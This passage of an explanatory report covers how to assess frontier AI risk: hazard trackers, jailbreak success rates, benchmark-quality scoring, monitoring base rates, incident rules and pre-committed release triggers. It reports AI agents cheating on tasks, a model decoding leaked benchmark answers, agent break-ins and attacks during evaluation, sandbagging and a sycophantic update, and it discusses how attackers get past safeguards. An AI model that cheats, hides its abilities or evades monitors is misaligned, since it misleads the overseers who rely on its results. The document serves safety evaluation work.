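where σ is the logistic function and a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges. A model that slightly prefers red might take a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101 but still choose a blue pot with $200, because the second choice has a wider range. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and abilities and tendencies together predicted better than either alone. The experiments covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and a colour preference, which the researchers deliberately pushed in either direction. Stealing passwords may be harder to place on such a scale.

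### Results by hazard

Publishing a separate result for each hazard is simpler. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website from a company that tests AI models, had reports on 78 models in early December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Four of the areas are catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and the other five are general ones such as security and bias. These are three of the results for models released in November:

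| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that one attempt to get around the model's safeguards succeeds, and the third gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. A customer who wants an agent to work unsupervised can look at only the third column.

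The success rate of a single attempt understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have a 44 percent chance of getting past Astra's biological safeguards at least once, and a 72 percent chance of getting past Neon's. Real attackers also adapt, and Gray Swan collects adaptive attacks through public competitions with prizes. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Only 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded, but about a quarter of the participants broke at least one model's safeguards.

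A weak model whose safeguards have been broken may agree to help with a weapon and then give useless advice, so safeguard results need a capability result next to them. Ren and colleagues' safetywashing study also suggests checking whether a hazard score merely rises or falls with general capability, because such a score adds little to an index.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, ranks models by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour, so good results on some tests can hide a bad result on another. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* uses a separate index for each of four hazards. This keeps cyber offence apart from biology, but each index still merges several tests. The paper reports that the highest value on the cyber offence index rose by 31 percent in a year.

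Gray Swan's tracker is free, but readers have to trust the company. It keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* shows that the company also sells evaluations to the developers it reports on. The company publishes an independence policy, and open methods would help, but a second tester with different customers would protect readers better. Coverage is also uneven. Astra's report has 16 results and Neon's has eight, so readers could mistake a missing result for a good one.

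### Rating the benchmarks themselves

Readers also need to know how far to trust the test behind each of these results. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 26 benchmarks and catalogued 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 steps that make this less likely or less serious. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, credits each benchmark for the steps its makers have taken.

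Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. The risk is severity times likelihood. For example, developers who can run the benchmark as often as they like can tune a model to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. Refusing to run evaluations on demand reduces the likelihood by 70 percent, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gains 0.56 points. A second step that halved the remaining likelihood would cut the risk to 0.12. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in five categories: correctness, consistency, comprehensiveness, intelligibility and longevity (whether the results stay meaningful over time). They then rescale each total so that 100 means the benchmark's makers have dealt with every known risk.

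Longevity was the main weakness. Only two of the 26 benchmarks scored above 28, and both keep their test material private. Academic researchers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, but published questions can leak into training data. Sixteen benchmarks also did nothing to address the risk of defining a task too broadly for the test to cover.

BenchRisk also reports an average, and McGregor and colleagues sensibly publish each benchmark's lowest category score beside it. WinoGrande, the commonsense test that Ho and colleagues used to fix their index's scale, came third with an average of 51 but scored 4 for longevity. The longevity score should matter more than the average to someone choosing a benchmark for next year's release decision.

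The ratings depend on judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Some of the researchers had also helped to create benchmarks on the list, including the top-scoring one, AILuminate. More importantly, a high score reflects precautions, and nobody has shown that users of high-scoring benchmarks make fewer mistakes. None of the 26 benchmarks covers hacking. The catalogue is probably most useful as a checklist for people who build or buy tests, since using it takes little more than careful reading by two reviewers.

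### Transcripts, incidents and real use

Transcripts show how a model got its score, which an aggregate leaves out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, collects cases in which reviewers found cheating by reading transcripts. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then located the answers online and decoded them.

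Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that it cheated on 15 of those 60. It might have solved those 15 honestly, so the evidence supports a score anywhere from 45 to 60. An assessor should use the lower figure when arguing that the model has a capability and the higher figure when arguing that it doesn't.

People can't read every transcript, but a language model can do much of the first sorting. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the test files. They compared three ways of detecting cheating with human review. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, though people still need to review ambiguous ones. Extra hidden tests improved detection very little.

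Monitoring after release can show how often real users ask for something and what happens next, which no test can. But it takes a lot of staff time when harms are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In 1,000 test runs where an agent cheats 80 times, it would raise about 73 alarms, and 72 would be correct. In 100 million conversations of which 1,000 are harmful, it would raise about 100,900 alarms, and only 900 would be correct. Staff would have to review more than a hundred conversations, many of them private, for each real case. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor what people do with their own copies.

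Incident reports cover the failures that someone has noticed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out two reporting rules. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows 15 days for critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules stop a developer from choosing which confirmed incidents to disclose, but they don't help with incidents that go unnoticed, as Opus 4.6's January break-in did for months. Regulators would also need usage figures to calculate an incident rate.

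### Evidence from inside the company

A developer's staff often use a model before anyone else does. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. An assessment made just before release would come too late for either the internal use or the evaluation.

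SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". Under both laws, the company largely decides what a report contains. The EU code calls for a description of how developers use a model, including to build other models.

Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard. A report would cover two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each, it would give evidence about means, motive and opportunity:

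- Means are the abilities needed to cause the harm. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one suggested indicator here, alongside harder facts such as the share of the company's real programming tasks that the model can complete.
- Motive is the inclination to cause it. For a model, the evidence includes tests in which it seems to be unobserved, and any misbehaviour staff have seen.
- Opportunity depends on permissions, monitoring and access controls, and on whether these have held up when testers attacked them.

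A capability score therefore bears on only one of the three arguments, that the model lacks the means, and this is the one most likely to weaken as models improve. Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and to explain any evidence it omits. The standard draws partly on what Anthropic already publishes. It is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents harm. Following it would take staff time, although companies could reuse recent evaluations and write less when little had changed.

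Outsiders can check such reports only if they can see what the company sees. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists the benefits of outside assessment as confirming safety claims, using independent methods and adding expertise. With internal access, reviewers can also examine unreleased models, read transcripts the company did not select, and interview staff. METR's recent estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress rose when METR included unreleased models. Reviewers can do much less in a short visit. In Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer lists nine outside testers, from biosecurity specialists to government institutes, but none had more than two to three weeks of continuous access before a release.

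People who read the reviews are in a weaker position, because companies remove confidential material. Some redactions are justified. A description of how a company watches its own employees would help a thief, so Delaney and colleagues would put it in a confidential annex for regulators. But when a company redacts the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's, readers get a conclusion they can't check. It helps if the reviewer can state publicly whether the redactions change the conclusion, but readers still have to trust the reviewer, so it matters who pays for the review and who can veto it.

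### More evidence or a clearer rule

All this evidence can make a decision worse if it makes it easier for a developer to justify what it already wants to do. A threshold on one score is crude, but everyone can see when a model has crossed it. With eight kinds of evidence, a developer can usually find something reassuring to cite. If each kind had an independent 20 percent chance of looking reassuring for a dangerous model, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one did.

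OpenAI had both favourable numbers and its expert testers' doubts when it released its sycophantic update. After the update failed, the company committed to letting such doubts block a release.

The remedy is to state in advance which result would change the decision. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as ordinary practice in risk management, where organisations set their criteria before they analyse a risk and then judge the results against them. It goes a step further than publishing a score with the action it supports, since the developer commits itself before it knows the score. An invented set of commitments for a new model might look like this:

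| Evidence | Result | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability index | More than 5 points above the last fully assessed model | Repeat all hazard tests before wide internal use |
| Cyber tests | Gets past a realistic network's detection rules | Add stronger cyber safeguards |
| Transcripts | Cheating or deliberate failure in over 2% of runs | Stop using low scores to rule out danger |
| Expert testers | Two of ten object to the model's behaviour | Delay release until a test addresses the objection |
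| Monitoring | One confirmed break-in | Suspend the activity until staff find the cause |

Each kind of evidence now has its own trigger, so a good user trial can't cancel out an expert's objection. The numbers are debatable, but critics could debate them before the release. The exercise also saves money, because an expensive study isn't worth running for a decision that no possible result would change.

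Anthropic's objection to fixed tests is still reasonable, since a list written in March may omit a danger that appears in June. A developer could handle this with a one-way rule, under which unexpected evidence can justify adding safeguards but not removing one that a listed result requires. Anyone relaxing a trigger would have to publish the change and the reasons before testing the next model. This would cause some unnecessary delays, particularly when a test turns out to be faulty, and a company under commercial pressure might still rewrite its list. But outsiders would notice, as they did when xAI dropped its numerical thresholds.

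Developers would also have to choose what to compare a model with. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a fixed baseline is consistent but could hold a careful company back while its competitors use weaker safeguards. A baseline that moves with the models already available avoids this, but it allows "risk creep", a rise in risk through steps that each look small. Delaney and colleagues use a moving baseline when they ask whether internal use adds meaningful risk beyond that of public models. Setting a fixed limit on total risk as well would at least show how far the baseline had moved.

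Their proposal does have clear triggers for a new report. A company would need one within 14 days if its previous safety argument was invalidated by a serious unforeseen incident or by a model riskier than any it had released, for example because the model had gained new abilities or permissions. Otherwise it would report every three months. The rules don't specify when a company must halt its AI work. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to adopt measurable, enforceable thresholds for doing so.

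### The place of the aggregate score

A capability index can serve several purposes in such a set of evidence, including signaling when to start an assessment. It gives a quick first answer to whether a new model is more generally capable than anything a company has released, although it could miss a specialist model.

An index also covers far more models over a longer period than most hazard tests do. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark had results for 20 models in December 2026, while Ho and colleagues' first index covered 179. Comparisons between companies and across years depend on that breadth. Outsiders can calculate an index from public results, so a developer has less control over it than over a selection of transcripts or a redacted report. The developer can still train its models for the benchmarks, however.

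An aggregate score is perhaps most useful as a check on the other evidence. Suppose a new model gains ten index points but its cyber score stays the same. Its hacking ability may not have changed, or the cyber test may be saturated, the software around the model may be faulty, or the model may be refusing or holding back. A developer who looked only at the cyber score might not read the transcripts that could distinguish between these explanations.
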